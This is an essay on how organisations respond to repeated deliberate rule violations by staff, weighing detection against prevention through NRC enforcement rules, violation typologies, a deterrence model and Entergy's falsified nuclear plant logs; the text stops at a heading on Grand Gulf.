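# Prevention and detection after repeated deliberate rule violations by staff

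## Deliberate violations and the two ways of responding to them

A deliberate violation is an act by someone who knows that a rule applies, understands it and breaks it anyway. At nuclear power plants, for example, workers walk hourly fire watch rounds, looking for smoke and flames, and sign a log to show that they did. A worker who signs for the last two rounds of a shift in advance and goes home commits a deliberate violation, and the log looks complete even though nobody walked those rounds.

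*Additional Information Regarding November 21, 2011, Predecisional Enforcement Conference* (Olson, 2011), a letter from the River Bend nuclear plant in Louisiana to its federal regulator, includes training slides with a case much like this one. In it, a supervisor named Pat knows that her staff sometimes pre-sign their logs to get the paperwork done before the shift ends. She believes they still walk the rounds, and she finds no sign of a missed round when she reviews the logs. The trainers then ask what would follow if the staff had signed early so they could leave early. Pat's review would have come out the same, because the person who skipped the round would also have written the record of it.

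When staff deliberately break rules again after managers have dealt with an earlier case, managers can respond in two broad ways. They can try to catch more violations, with audits, cameras and record checks, or they can change the work, the supervision and the culture so that fewer people break the rules. Most of the definitions below come from the US nuclear industry, which documents such cases in detail, but any organisation whose safety depends on staff following rules, including AI developers, faces the same choice.

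### What counts as deliberate

Many false log entries are unintentional. Psychologists who study accidents distinguish slips, mistakes and violations. In a slip, the worker has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by walking the round and then signing on the wrong line. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when a worker checks the wrong corridor believing it is the right one. In a violation, the worker knows what the rule requires and does something else. (The next section covers the types of violation and their causes.) A clearer form helps with slips and better instruction helps with mistakes, but neither does much about a person who already knows the rule.

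The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a separate regulation for each side of this distinction. They are 10 CFR 50.9 and 10 CFR 50.5, both in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR).

Under 50.9, any information that a plant owner gives the NRC, or keeps because the NRC requires it, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. This includes fire watch logs. According to the slides that Olson enclosed, information is material if it could influence the agency's work, whether or not the agency relied on it, and honest mistakes are violations too. Intent only affects the penalty. In another of the training cases, a technical adviser telephones the NRC and reports that a fire is out. He had checked with a control room operator, who had assumed this from his instruments. Neither lied, but the report was inaccurate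 because the fire burned for two more minutes.

Whether someone has violated 50.5, by contrast, depends on what they knew. eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* (1998) defines deliberate misconduct as an intentional act or omission that the person knows would put the owner in breach of an NRC rule, order or licence condition, or that the person knows breaks a procedure, instruction, contract or policy of the owner or its contractors. The prohibition applies if the conduct causes the owner to break an NRC requirement "or would have caused, if not detected", so a worker has still committed the offence if a supervisor catches the scheme in time. The rule also bars people from deliberately submitting information that they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. It applies to contractors and suppliers as well as employees.

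Entergy, the company that ran River Bend, taught its staff to break this definition into five tests. The person must have:

- acted voluntarily,
- known that a requirement existed,
- understood it,
- known that it applied, and
- known that the action went against it.

A worker who signs for rounds and goes home without walking them meets all five tests. A worker who pre-signs and then walks the round is a harder case. A signature means that somebody has done the step, so the entry is false when it is written. But a worker who has watched every colleague pre-sign for years may not know that it breaks a rule, and so would not meet the last test.

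The two regulations have separate histories. The NRC's *History of Enforcement Policy* lists the policy change on complete and accurate information under December 1987 and the first Deliberate Misconduct Rule under August 1991.

The NRC also uses a wider category, the willful violation, which includes careless disregard as well as deliberate violations and falsification. Wright, the agency's chairman, approved a redraft of its enforcement policy in a 2025 vote sheet, *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*. The attached glossary defines careless disregard as reckless indifference to whether a requirement exists, what it means or whether it applies. The offender typically suspects that the conduct may break a rule and goes ahead without checking. An example would be a worker who half remembers hearing that the fire watch had ended and stops walking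 it without asking anyone.

### Detection controls and prevention controls

A detection control finds a violation after it has happened. For the fire watch, a plant could compare the log with records from the badge readers on the doors along the route, or have a supervisor check a random sample of rounds against camera footage. The industry calls such a check an integrity audit when the plant repeats it on a schedule to confirm that people did the work they recorded.

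A prevention control makes the violation harder, less tempting or unnecessary. For example, if staff on a fire watch log rounds they didn't walk, a handheld device that accepts an entry only after the worker scans a tag in the room makes false entries harder. Having enough people on the night shift to walk the rounds without rushing makes false entries less tempting. If the fire watch is standing in for a broken smoke detector, repairing the detector removes the need for the rounds.

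Prevention and detection overlap. Workers who know that somebody compares the log with the door records may walk the round because they expect to get caught otherwise, so a detection control also prevents violations through deterrence. How strong this effect should be is again a matter for theory. A prevention control can also help with detection. The tag scanner is there to block false entries, but it also leaves a time-stamped trail for an auditor.

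This makes success hard to measure. The number of violations an organisation finds is the actual number multiplied by its detection rate, the share it catches. Suppose staff falsify 100 log entries in a year and the plant finds 10. The plant starts comparing logs with door records, staff hear about it, and the next year they falsify 60 entries, of which the plant finds 30. Recorded violations have tripled while real ones have fallen by 40%. If the plant then dropped the comparison and the figures reversed, recorded violations would fall while real ones rose.

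### From problem report to effectiveness review

Nuclear plants deal with violations through a corrective action program, a standing process for tracking, evaluating and fixing problems. It starts with a problem report, called a condition report. River Bend opened one on April 4, 2011, after an investigation into internet use by operators at the reactor controls. The investigation and other incidents across the site had persuaded senior managers that the plant's safety culture (the shared habits that determine how much weight safety gets against schedule, cost and convenience) was getting worse.

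The next step is the root cause evaluation, a structured inquiry into why the violation happened and how to prevent another. (Since July 2026 the NRC's staff manual has used "underlying cause" instead of "root cause", according to the agency's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026).) In Olson's account, the immediate cause at River Bend was that licensed operators had failed to hold themselves to strict compliance with procedures. That is true of nearly any deliberate violation and explains very little. A useful evaluation must also establish why the conduct seemed acceptable to the people present and why nobody stopped it.

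The extent of condition review then determines how widely the same problem exists elsewhere. Hanford Vit Plant's *Record Falsification Case Study*, a discussion sheet for staff at another nuclear site, shows why this step matters. In 2009, at a fuel factory under construction in South Carolina, a senior engineer let a junior engineer sign the senior's name on 37 documents meant to verify that field drawings matched the design drawings. Anyone who finds one such signature has to check how many more there are and whether other pairs of engineers have the same arrangement. The company's investigation included an extent of condition review. River Bend widened its response from the operations department to the whole site.

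The fuel factory's corrective actions were revised procedures, training and several safety culture initiatives. River Bend's managers held meetings for all employees, trained supervisors, set up a safety culture committee and sent teams to observe control room and field crews three times a month. Most of these measures aim to prevent violations by persuading staff to follow the rules. The observations serve both prevention and detection, since a team that watches a crew can discourage bad habits as well as catch them.

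The last step is the effectiveness review, a later check on whether the action achieved its purpose. It is the easiest step to do badly, because completed actions are much easier to count than violations. A good review of the fire watch case would check whether people had stopped signing for rounds they never walked, which would require a way of finding false entries at least as good as the one that exposed the problem. Olson's summary of River Bend's response, written less than eight months after the condition report, describes meetings, training and observations at some length but gives no figure for rule-breaking before or after.

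### How the NRC treats willfulness, and what it rewards

NRC (2026), a notice in the Federal Register, put the revised enforcement policy into effect on February 27, 2026. In the draft that Wright approved, the agency sorts violations into four severity levels, with Level I the most serious, and considers fines for Levels I to III. Willful violations typically rate at least Level III, so a willful act can rank above the same act done innocently. The NRC treats willful violations more severely because it cannot inspect everything and depends on owners and their staff to act with integrity and tell it the truth. In deciding how far to raise the level, NRC staff weigh the offender's seniority and training, the possible consequences, whether the person acted deliberately or carelessly, and any gain from the act.

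Willfulness also changes how the NRC classifies a violation at a power reactor. Most violations get a colour rating, which normally carries no fine, but willful ones get a severity level and can lead to a fine.

Whether the owner then pays depends mainly on two credits. The first is for identification, meaning that the owner found the problem. The second is for correction that was prompt and comprehensive. The flowchart in NRC (2025), the August 2025 edition of the policy, and the text of Wright's draft lead to the same results for a Level III violation, before any use of discretion:

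| Level III violation | Credit for finding it | Credit for correcting it | Normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not willful, no other escalated case in about two years | Not considered | Yes | No fine |
| Not willful, no other escalated case in about two years | Not considered | No | Base fine |
| Willful | Yes | Yes | No fine |
| Willful | Yes | No | Base fine |
| Willful | No | Yes | Base fine |
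| Willful | No | No | Double the base fine |

So for a willful violation, each credit is worth one base fine. In the table attached to Wright's draft, which the NRC adjusts for inflation, that is $175,000 for a Level III violation at a power reactor.

The identification credit rewards detection generously. Staff should normally grant it whenever the owner or its contractor finds the problem before it leads to an event, even if the owner missed earlier chances to find it. Problems found through audits, tests and design reviews all qualify. An owner with no forged logs also owes no fine, but among owners that have them, those that looked for them fare better under the policy.

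The correction credit is meant to reward prevention. To earn it, an owner has to take lasting action to prevent a recurrence and other violations with similar underlying causes. But NRC staff normally judge the correction too early to know whether it will work, at a predecisional enforcement conference, a meeting held before the agency settles the penalty. If the correction fails, that can count against the owner later, but only if someone finds the repeat violation. The NRC calls a violation repetitive if the owner's response to an earlier one, usually within the past two years, should have prevented it.

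The NRC can forgo a formal citation for a willful violation that would otherwise rate below Level III, but only if the owner found the violation and promptly reported it, the offender holds a low-level position, and the violation neither involved management nor resulted from lax oversight. The owner must also have responded firmly enough to deter other staff, and the head of the NRC's enforcement office must approve. A history of isolated willful violations counts as evidence of lax oversight, so this leniency is harder to get after a repeat.

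Some cases end in a settlement instead. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), a law firm's account of the revision, notes that the NRC typically seeks broader corrective actions in settlements than it could get through ordinary enforcement. The NRC can write these actions into a confirmatory order, which makes what the owner has agreed to do binding. It did this more than once with Entergy.

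According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), the NRC took 71 escalated actions in 2025. Of these, 56 (79%) ended in a notice of violation without a fine, and 12 brought fines, including two that involved willfulness. The NRC seems too generous in reading the 79% as a sign that its approach is working and that most owners find and correct their own violations. As the table shows, an owner with a first non-willful Level III violation avoids a fine just by correcting the problem, even if an NRC inspector found it. The 71 actions also exclude violations that neither the owner nor the inspector found.

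The gap between recorded and actual violations makes it difficult to choose between detection and prevention. Tighter auditing can raise the recorded count while conduct improves, and the count can be low in the year after a popular training programme because nobody checked carefully. After staff have knowingly broken the same rule again, a manager needs to know which mix of detection and prevention controls lowers the true number of violations.

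## What theory predicts about monitoring, sanctions and redesigned work

The right mix of monitoring, sanctions and redesigned work depends on why people are breaking the rule. Suppose one worker skips a fire watch round because everybody on her shift does, and another because his supervisor has given him two routes to walk in the same hour. Both leave the same false entry in the log. Stricter checks might stop the first worker but could do little about the second. Psychologists have sorted violations by cause so that managers can choose a remedy that fits, while economists have focused on what a person gains and risks by breaking a rule.

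### Four types of violation

Most safety guidance sorts violations into some version of four types: routine, situational, optimising and exceptional. The psychologist James Reason describes them in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. Patrick Hudson and his colleagues, who worked with oil companies, use much the same list in *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016). The two lists are not independent, because Reason and Hudson also wrote a manual together, *Bending the rules II* (Hudson, Lawton and colleagues).

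The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, goes furthest in matching remedies to types of violation. In 1995, when managers could find little practical advice on deliberate breaches, it published *Improving compliance with safety critical procedures*. The remedies below come from its later handbook, *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), which leaves out the optimising type.

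A violation is routine when breaking the rule has become the group's normal way of working, as when staff pre-sign a fire watch log because everyone does it. Reason compares routine violations to the muddy tracks people wear across a park when the paved paths are indirect. He thinks these habits form where the official procedure is clumsy and managers rarely punish violations or reward compliance. HSE counts weak enforcement among the causes, and its first suggestion is regular monitoring to make detection more likely. It also suggests that managers drop unnecessary rules, make the rest practical, explain the reasons for them, involve staff in writing them, and fix design faults that tempt people to cut corners, such as slow equipment or frequent false alarms.

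Situational violations come from conditions that make a rule hard or impossible to follow, such as too few staff or missing equipment. Reason gives the example of British Rail shunters, who coupled wagons together. The rule book forbade them to stand between moving wagons, but some couplings were too short to reach unless the impact squeezed the buffers together, so shunters had to stand in the gap to attach those wagons as they met. In British Rail's last years, shunters died between the buffers every year. Catching every shunter who broke the rule would not have made it possible to couple those wagons within the rules. For situational violations, HSE recommends better working conditions, job design and planning, along with appropriate supervision and a positive safety culture.

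Situational violations can turn into routine ones. According to Reason's chapter, workers first break a rule because they see no other way to finish the job, then notice that the forbidden way is easier and make a habit of it. The two types are hard to separate even in HSE's handbook, which lists under routine violations a Dutch railway workforce in which 95% thought they couldn't finish on time if they followed every rule, which sounds situational. At a plant with repeated violations, removing the original cause may therefore not be enough. If short staffing led to the false entries, staff may keep making them out of habit even after the plant hires more people.

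People commit optimising violations to get something besides the finished task, such as excitement, relief from boredom or a chance to show off. Reason mentions ships' officers who sail close to another vessel to demonstrate their skill. Hudson and colleagues expect more of these violations in long, monotonous jobs such as monitoring, and where rules seem outdated or too restrictive. Neither source gives a remedy for this type alone, but those causes suggest changing the job. HSE's handbook describes such changes, including adding variety and giving workers more say over how and when they do each task, although it recommends them for job satisfaction and mental health. Reason writes that young men with a high opinion of their own skills break the most rules, but he sees little use in blaming temperament because society has no acceptable way to act on it.

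Exceptional violations are rare and happen when something has already gone wrong. In a case that Reason says has occurred several times, one of two people inspecting an oil pipeline jumps into a pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. His colleague was trained to stay out and radio for help, but jumps in and collapses too. The colleague isn't thinking about whether anyone will catch him, so cameras and penalties wouldn't stop him. HSE recommends more training for emergencies, risk assessments that allow for violations, and less pressure to act quickly in unfamiliar situations.

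Falsified records don't fit this scheme well. HSE and Hudson both say that most violators are trying to get the job done, but someone who signs for a round without doing it and goes home has left the job undone. The longer list from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, includes breaking rules for the employer's real or supposed benefit. A forged log might belong there if the worker wanted to spare the plant an awkward report. But if the worker wanted to leave early, remedies designed for people struggling to finish a task may not help much.

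### Disagreement about detection

Hudson and colleagues sort remedies into two divisions. The first, which they recommend, contains:

- supervision in the form of coaching, planning and setting an example,
- analysis of past violations and of conditions that invite new ones,
- structured discussions that end in agreed actions,
- better procedures, and
- "direct management", which means varying procedures as circumstances demand.

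Hudson and colleagues put detection in the second division, with selection, training, reporting and incentives (including punishment). They consider these measures less effective and warn of side effects. For instance, people hired for being compliant will also follow bad procedures. Training can make people feel so capable that they see less need for the rules. Detection and reporting can cause strain, and both need a culture in which people don't fear blame.

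HSE puts detection at the top of its list for routine violations, while Hudson puts it in the second tier. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, an adaptation of the HSE advice by Ireland's regulator, the HSA, lists both more supervision and removing the reasons to cut corners, without ranking them.

The two positions probably start from different workplaces. HSE has in mind places where nobody enforces the rule. Hudson's ranking relies on a survey of North Sea oil workers whose companies, according to the paper, already handled supervision and punishment well enough that extra effort would add little. That is a good reason not to send more supervisors to a well-run platform, but a much weaker reason not to send them to a plant where nobody has compared the fire watch log with the door records for years. The paper is also inconsistent about supervision. Its main text contrasts the recommended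 kind with policing, but the list at the end includes advice to managers to watch people more closely.

### The deterrence model

Economists treat a violation as a choice that depends on costs and benefits, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. In a simple version, a person breaks the rule when

b > p·s + c

Here b is what the person gains by breaking the rule instead of following it, p is the chance of getting caught, and s is how bad the sanction is for the person. The inner and social burden of breaking the rule, such as guilt, worry and colleagues' disapproval, is c, which varies a good deal between people. Hudson and colleagues call those who feel bad about breaking a rule "sheep" and those who don't "wolves".

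In a hypothetical example, a fire watch worker can sign for the last rounds of his shift without walking them. He values the time and effort he would save at $70. He has a 2% chance of getting caught and losing $1,000 in pay, so the expected penalty is $20. Avoiding guilt and the risk of disapproval is worth another $40 to him. The $70 gain is more than the $60 total, so he skips the rounds.

The plant could raise p to 4% by comparing more log entries with the door records. The expected penalty would then be $40 and the total cost $80, so he would walk the rounds. It could instead repair some of the broken smoke detectors, which would shorten the route and cut his gain from skipping it to $50. He would then walk the rounds even if the chance of getting caught stayed at 2%.

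The two measures also have the same effect across a larger group. Suppose 100 workers face the same costs, and their gains from skipping are spread evenly between $0 and $100. At first, the 40 workers who would gain more than $60 break the rule. Doubling p reduces that number to 20, and so does taking $20 off everyone's gain.

The formula alone therefore doesn't favor redesign over monitoring. Reason prefers redesign in his chapter because the benefits of a violation come at once, while the penalty or accident seems remote to people, and more so after each violation that goes well. The formula uses the worker's own estimate of p. A worker who has skipped 50 rounds without trouble may put it close to zero, and a new audit won't change his mind until he hears of somebody getting caught. But he notices a shorter route the first time he walks it. Reason therefore advises managers to make compliance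 more rewarding, with procedures that describe the quickest workable way to do the job, rather than increase the penalties.

Monitoring also gives people a motive to hide their violations. A worker who faces a 4% risk of being caught can walk the round, or he can lower that risk, p, by asking a friend to carry his badge past the door readers. If the round is easy to walk, he has no reason to ask.

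Harsher sanctions have a similar weakness. In theory, doubling the sanction (s) raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the probability of incurring it (p). But colleagues may be less willing to report someone who could lose his job as a result, and supervisors less willing to write him up, so the expected penalty could stay the same.

The case for monitoring is strongest when managers can do little to reduce b, the benefit a worker gets from breaking the rule. Going home early is worth something to almost everyone, however well the plant designs the fire watch. Some redesigns also cost far more than an audit.

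The four types of violation fit the formula differently. A routine violation has a low c, because colleagues do the same thing and nobody disapproves. In a situational violation, b is very large because the alternative is to leave the work unfinished, and no realistic value of p will outweigh it. If a plant already supervises its staff closely, the people who still break rules will mostly be those with a very large b, which may be why Hudson and colleagues expected so little from further supervision in the North Sea. An optimising violator gets part of b from the thrill or the display of skill. The formula doesn't describe the man who jumps into the gas-filled pit, because he makes no such calculation.

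### How monitoring can change the inner cost

So far c has stayed fixed while p and b changed. Economists such as Bruno Frey have argued that control can lower c, an effect they call motivation crowding. If a worker walks his rounds because he thinks it is right, or because his supervisor trusts him to, and the plant then puts a camera over the door, he may conclude that the plant doesn't trust him and feel that he owes it less. He may also start to treat the round as something he does to avoid a penalty, and then have little reason to do it where the camera can't see.

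Detailed rules from outside can have a similar effect on whole companies. According to Hale, Borys and Adams in *Safety regulation*, companies tend to follow the letter of such rules at best, with as little commitment as possible, and to stop seeing the risk as theirs to manage. Small firms often wait for an inspector to visit and then do what they are told. This concerns governments and firms rather than supervisors and staff, but the proposed cause, a loss of ownership, is close to crowding.

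Monitoring can also raise c if staff regard it as fair. A worker who walks every round has reason to resent colleagues who sign and go home, and may welcome a check that exposes them. Reason attributes to violators the thoughts that everyone does it, that the company really wants it, and that managers will ignore it. A visible check makes all of these harder to believe. HSE similarly notes that staff can take managers' silence as approval. On this view, a plant lowers c by never checking its logs.

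Monitoring should be fairer if managers face the same checks as everyone else, if staff know the reason for them, and if a worker can explain a missed round before anyone decides on a penalty. How staff are supervised probably matters too. HSE's handbook links close supervision and constant criticism to stress and poor health, though it doesn't cover their effect on rule-breaking.

The table extends the invented example. The worker decides by comparing his gain with the total cost. The last column covers the group of 100.

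| Change | Worker's gain (b) | Expected penalty (p·s) | Inner and social cost (c) | Total cost | Worker's choice | Violators among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 | $20 | $40 | $60 | Skips | 40 |
| Higher p | $70 | $40 | $40 | $80 | Walks | 20 |
| Lower b | $50 | $20 | $40 | $60 | Walks | 20 |
| Higher p, resented | $70 | $40 | $15 | $55 | Skips | 45 |
| Higher p, seen as fair | $70 | $40 | $45 | $85 | Walks | 15 |

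An audit that staff resent will increase the number of violators if it lowers their own reluctance to break the rules (c) by more than it raises the expected penalty (p·s). Crowding out should therefore do the most damage where c was high and the new checks are weak, for example among conscientious staff who are inspected only occasionally and find the inspections slightly insulting. It can do little harm where c is already close to zero, as it may be after years of routine violations. Theory doesn't determine which effect will be larger in a given workplace, and only experiments can measure it.

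### Two models of rules

All of this assumes that the rule is worth following. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules and found two models of what rules are for. In the first, experts and managers write rules and impose them as fixed limits on workers' choices, and managers try to suppress violations. In the second, workers are experts who build up rules through practice, and competence largely means adapting those rules to situations too varied for any rule book to cover.

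An organisation that accepts the first model will respond to repeated violations with more checks and penalties, while one that accepts the second will also ask whether the rule still suits the work. Hale and Borys try to take lessons from both models and propose a framework centred on monitoring and adapting the rules. Managers would still collect information about violations, but they would use it to correct the rules as well as staff behaviour.

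Rules are likely to become less suited to the work they govern. Reason notes that organisations keep amending procedures after accidents, usually to forbid what someone did just before the most recent one. The rules permit fewer actions while the required work stays the same, until staff can't do some of it without breaking the rules. Workers then develop their own ways of doing the job. At a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used their own informal notes on how to do the job.

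Hale and colleagues explain part of this by the way rules are worded. A goal rule sets an outcome, such as discovering any fire within an hour. A process rule sets out how to arrive at a safe method, such as by assessing the risks of each area and choosing a way to watch it. An action rule prescribes the behaviour, such as walking a given route every hour and signing the log. The more an organisation relies on action rules, the more rules it needs, and the more situations there are where a rule doesn't fit or is even dangerous.

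But action rules are also the easiest to check. An auditor can find out whether somebody walked the route at 3 a.m. far more easily than whether the area was well watched. A manager who wants better detection will therefore tend to write more action rules, and each new rule will sometimes give a sensible worker a reason to break it.

Sometimes breaking a rule is the right thing to do, but an audit that measures only compliance would still count it as a violation. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, the emergency procedure sent workers to the accommodation area, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most who obeyed died, while a group of divers who broke the procedure and went down to the bottom of the platform survived.

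The second model has its own risks if it means that each worker quietly adapts the rules. Hudson and colleagues point out that people who break a rule usually assume that everyone else is following the rules. A worker who skips a gas test may be safe until somebody nearby, trusting that the test was done, makes a spark. Workers can avoid this by proposing a change that everyone then hears about, but they have to admit that they aren't following the present rule, and few will if the usual response is a penalty. A false signature is a different matter because it conceals the information needed to revise the rule. If the 3 a.m. round is pointless, a manager can learn more from an honest blank in the log than from a forged entry.

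### Why recorded counts mislead

The number of recorded violations is a poor guide to whether any of these remedies works, because it depends on the detection rate as well as on how many violations occur. If violations fall from 100 to 60 while the detection rate rises from 10% to 40%, the plant records 24 violations instead of 10.

Someone who sees only the recorded counts of 10 and 24 can't tell this plant from one where the detection rate stayed at 10% and violations rose from 100 to 240. A manager whose bonus depends on the recorded count can also easily lower it by looking less carefully.

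Random audits at a fixed rate address this by keeping the detection rate constant. An hourly fire watch on one route produces 8,760 log entries a year. The plant could pick 10% of them at random, 876 entries, and compare each with the door records. If the comparison catches every false entry in the sample, the audit should find about 10 when the log contains 100 and about 6 when it contains 60. The audit count falls when violations fall, and multiplying it by ten gives an estimate of the total. If the comparison misses a fifth of the false entries, the count will still show the right trend, as long as that fraction stays the same every year.

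Chance can hide a real improvement when an audit finds few violations. If false entries fall from 100 to 60 and the plant audits 10% of entries each year, there is a little under one chance in five that it will find at least as many false entries in the second year as in the first. If it audits 40% each year, it can expect to find 40 false entries in the first year and 24 in the second, and the chance of missing the improvement falls below 1%. Plants with few violations therefore need large samples or several years of data to detect an improvement.

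The plant also has to count violations found in random audits separately from those it finds in other ways. Tip-offs and checks on suspected workers are often the best way to catch people, but the number they catch depends on how many colleagues talk and how hard the investigators look. Adding these cases to the random sample would again make the count depend on reporting and investigation effort as well as on how many violations occur.

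Fixed-rate audits measure violations and also deter them, particularly among repeat offenders. If 10% of entries are audited, a worker who falsifies one entry has a 90% chance of avoiding a check. If he falsifies two entries a night for 20 nights, the chance that at least one is checked is about 98%.

This deterrent effect complicates the comparison with earlier years. Staff may change their behaviour once they learn about the audit, so its first year doesn't show how they behaved without it. A plant that has kept its old door records can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample from those too.

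Staff may also learn to defeat the check, for example by opening each door without looking into the room. The audit would then find fewer false entries even though conduct had not improved. Supervisors can watch a few randomly chosen rounds on camera to test whether a clean door record still means someone did the work. Some violations, such as standing between moving wagons, leave no record. To count those, someone has to watch the work or ask the people who do it.

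## Repeated falsified records in the Entergy nuclear fleet, 2009 to 2022

Entergy, the company that ran River Bend, held licences for eleven reactors in 2016. Over more than a decade, staff and contractors at several of its plants knowingly broke NRC rules, often by signing for work they hadn't done. The NRC issued at least four confirmatory orders to the company between 2009 and 2018. Entergy took corrective action each time, but more cases always came to light afterwards. At first it mostly tried to persuade people to follow the rules, and later it added a good deal of checking. The long public record shows one company trying both approaches, though not as a planned test of them.

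### The 2010 training

The 2009 order arose at Palisades, an Entergy plant in Michigan. According to the training slides Olson enclosed with his letter, the NRC required Entergy to teach the workforce at all its plants how important it is to give the agency complete and accurate information. Between June and October 2010, senior managers taught a course in person to supervisors, engineers, project managers and licensing staff. Starting in July, everyone else took a computer-based version.

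The course was aimed mainly at preventing honest errors. The slides list the fleet's recent lapses, such as inaccurate information about underground cables, wrong medical details on operators' forms and incomplete radiation records, but describe none as deliberate. In most of the drills, a well-meaning employee is about to tell the NRC something he hasn't checked. Such practice can reduce mistakes but does little to prevent deliberate false entries. The slides also cover penalties, up to criminal prosecution, which might deter some people. But the course gave Entergy no new way to catch violators, so staff had little reason to think they were more likely to be caught.

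### River Bend's unblocked computer

On June 29, 2010, as the course was getting under way, River Bend opened a condition report about the computer at the reactor controls. The operations manager thought the plant had blocked the computer's access to outside websites, but this preventive control didn't exist, and apparently nobody had checked. Some operators had gone online while on watch, although site procedures banned distracting activities at the controls.

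When River Bend's managers began their wider inquiry into safety culture in April 2011, they grouped the internet use with five other problems. Crews had twice put fuel assemblies in the wrong place, and had once damaged the refuelling equipment by moving it with an assembly only partly lifted out of the core. A pump had tripped for reasons nobody could fully establish. Outside evaluators had found maintenance workers who didn't follow procedures consistently. Most of the five look like slips, mistakes or equipment faults rather than deliberate violations.

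The inquiry team reviewed more than 8,000 condition reports from about a year and found 855 that touched on safety culture. It also collected survey responses from 430 employees and interviewed about 87 people. It concluded that middle managers and supervisors had "situational standards", meaning that they let safety slip when the plant was busy, above all during refuelling outages, and that workers followed their example. This could plausibly cause a lot of rule-breaking, but it is a less convincing explanation of why an operator would browse the web on watch, which sounds more like boredom. The team wanted one cause for six quite different problems, so it settled on a very general one and proposed general remedies.

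Most of these measures, such as the meetings and the supervisor training, were for prevention, while the crew observations served both prevention and detection. New codes for marking safety culture problems in condition reports helped with detection, but only of problems that somebody had already reported.

The team also planned for managers to review the new programme's effectiveness six months after it started. They would look at observations, condition reports, supervisors' coaching records and a survey or interviews, and would call the programme a success if its own safety culture metrics came out white or green. The plan did not include checking the control room computer's browsing history, which would have been the direct way to find out whether operators had stopped browsing.

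The team also decided that there was no wider extent of condition to look for, because safety culture already covers a whole site. The analysis therefore did not consider whether operators at Entergy's other plants could also access the internet. A similar case later came up at one of those plants.

The NRC issued another order on January 26, 2012. A later letter about its completion, from regional administrator William Dean, lists the licences of the entire fleet. Another order settled a case at Palisades, where water had leaked through the control room ceiling in May 2011. According to the NRC's announcement, four employees willfully failed to record in the corrective action program that a particular tank was the source, which delayed Entergy's response. The leak didn't damage any safety equipment, but the violation also weakened the plant's means of detection, because a corrective action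 program can only deal with problems that people record in it.

### Skipped fire watches at Waterford

The 2010 slides described workers who sign their fire watch logs in advance and leave early. Three years later, contractors at Waterford, an Entergy plant in Louisiana, did something similar. According to the NRC's *In the Matter of All Power Reactor Licensees* (2016), seven of them repeatedly skipped hourly rounds between July 2013 and April 2014 and initialled the log as if they had walked them. The skipping continued for some weeks after the NRC's investigators opened their case on February 3, 2014.

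An Entergy supervisor received information that the contractors might be cheating and willfully did nothing. In January 2014, a contractor manager gave incomplete information to the official who decides who may enter the plant unescorted. The official needed to know whether one of the fire watch workers was trustworthy before deciding whether to restore that worker's access.

The supervisor's inaction at Waterford matters for the choice between detection and prevention, because better detection only helps if the results go to somebody who will use them. Waterford had a warning before it had any electronic records, but the supervisor who received it didn't act.

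Entergy had taken several measures by the time it settled with the NRC in February 2016, and the order of April 2016 added more.

| Remedy | Type | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic tour records, from October 2014 | Both | Make a false entry harder and leave a record to audit |
| Comparison of tours with keycard or door alarm histories | Detection | Shows whether anyone opened the doors on the route |
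| Observation of a fire watch at least twice a month | Both | Supervisors see how people do the round, and workers know they may have company |
| Clearer duties, and a log that workers carry and mark as they go | Prevention | Leaves less room for confusion and for filling in the log afterwards |
| One corporate lead and a common procedure for the fleet | Prevention | Gives every plant the same requirements |
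| Supervisor training on reporting doubts about a worker | Detection | Gets warnings to the people who control access |
| A stricter process for restoring suspended access | Prevention | Keeps untrustworthy workers away from the job |
| A psychologist's review of past integrity cases | Prevention | Looks for common causes and recommends changes |
| Briefings on why the fire watch matters | Prevention | Give workers a reason to walk the round |

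The most direct way to check for a false log is to compare it with keycard records. A reviewer takes a signed entry, say for a 2 a.m. round of four rooms, and pulls the door system's record of that worker's badge for the hour around 2 a.m. He checks whether the badge was read at all four doors, at a pace someone on foot could manage. He accepts the entry if it was, and asks the worker to explain if there are no reads.

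A badge record may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a failed reader or a worker following a colleague through an open door. Door alarm histories are weaker evidence than badge records because they only show that a door opened, and entering a room with neither a reader nor an alarm leaves no record. The order let Waterford use either kind of record and didn't specify how many entries to compare, so the check could be thorough or almost nominal.

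An hourly fire watch produces about 730 rounds a month on a single route, so the twice-monthly observation by itself covers less than 0.3% of them. A worker who occasionally skipped rounds would run almost no risk of meeting an observer, and he could walk the round properly when one turned up. Supervisors can learn other things from going along, such as whether the route is too long to finish in an hour.

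The electronic system has much better coverage because every round leaves a record, but the chance of detection depends on whether anybody reads the records. Waterford also kept the paper log, so reviewers could compare two accounts of the same round.

The briefings address a different cause, which is that a fire watch can easily seem pointless. The work is dull, staff nearly always find nothing, and a contractor may not know which smoke detector is out of service. The NRC gave Entergy three months to brief all its fire watch personnel on why the task matters to reactor safety, and nine months to look for other tasks whose importance might not be obvious to the people doing them. In terms of the deterrence model, the briefings are meant to make staff feel worse about skipping a round.

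The NRC also gave Entergy nine months for the psychologist's review of the fleet's integrity cases over the previous five years. The psychologist had to evaluate the earlier fleet-wide training too, which was a sensible requirement six years after the 2010 course. Entergy described its training on the two regulations as being for all Entergy employees. If that excluded contractors, the seven people on the fire watch may never have seen the slide about pre-signed logs.

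Before the order, Waterford reviewed the effectiveness of its own measures and concluded that they worked, which may well have been true of the fire watch. But Entergy's checks for similar trouble elsewhere dealt mostly with procedures. Each of the other plants considered whether its written procedures had the gaps that the Waterford inquiry had found, and all but one concluded that they didn't. A plant with an excellent fire watch procedure can still have false fire watch logs, but none of these reviews, as the order describes them, involved comparing the other plants' logs with their door records.

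### Grand Gulf and the 2018 order

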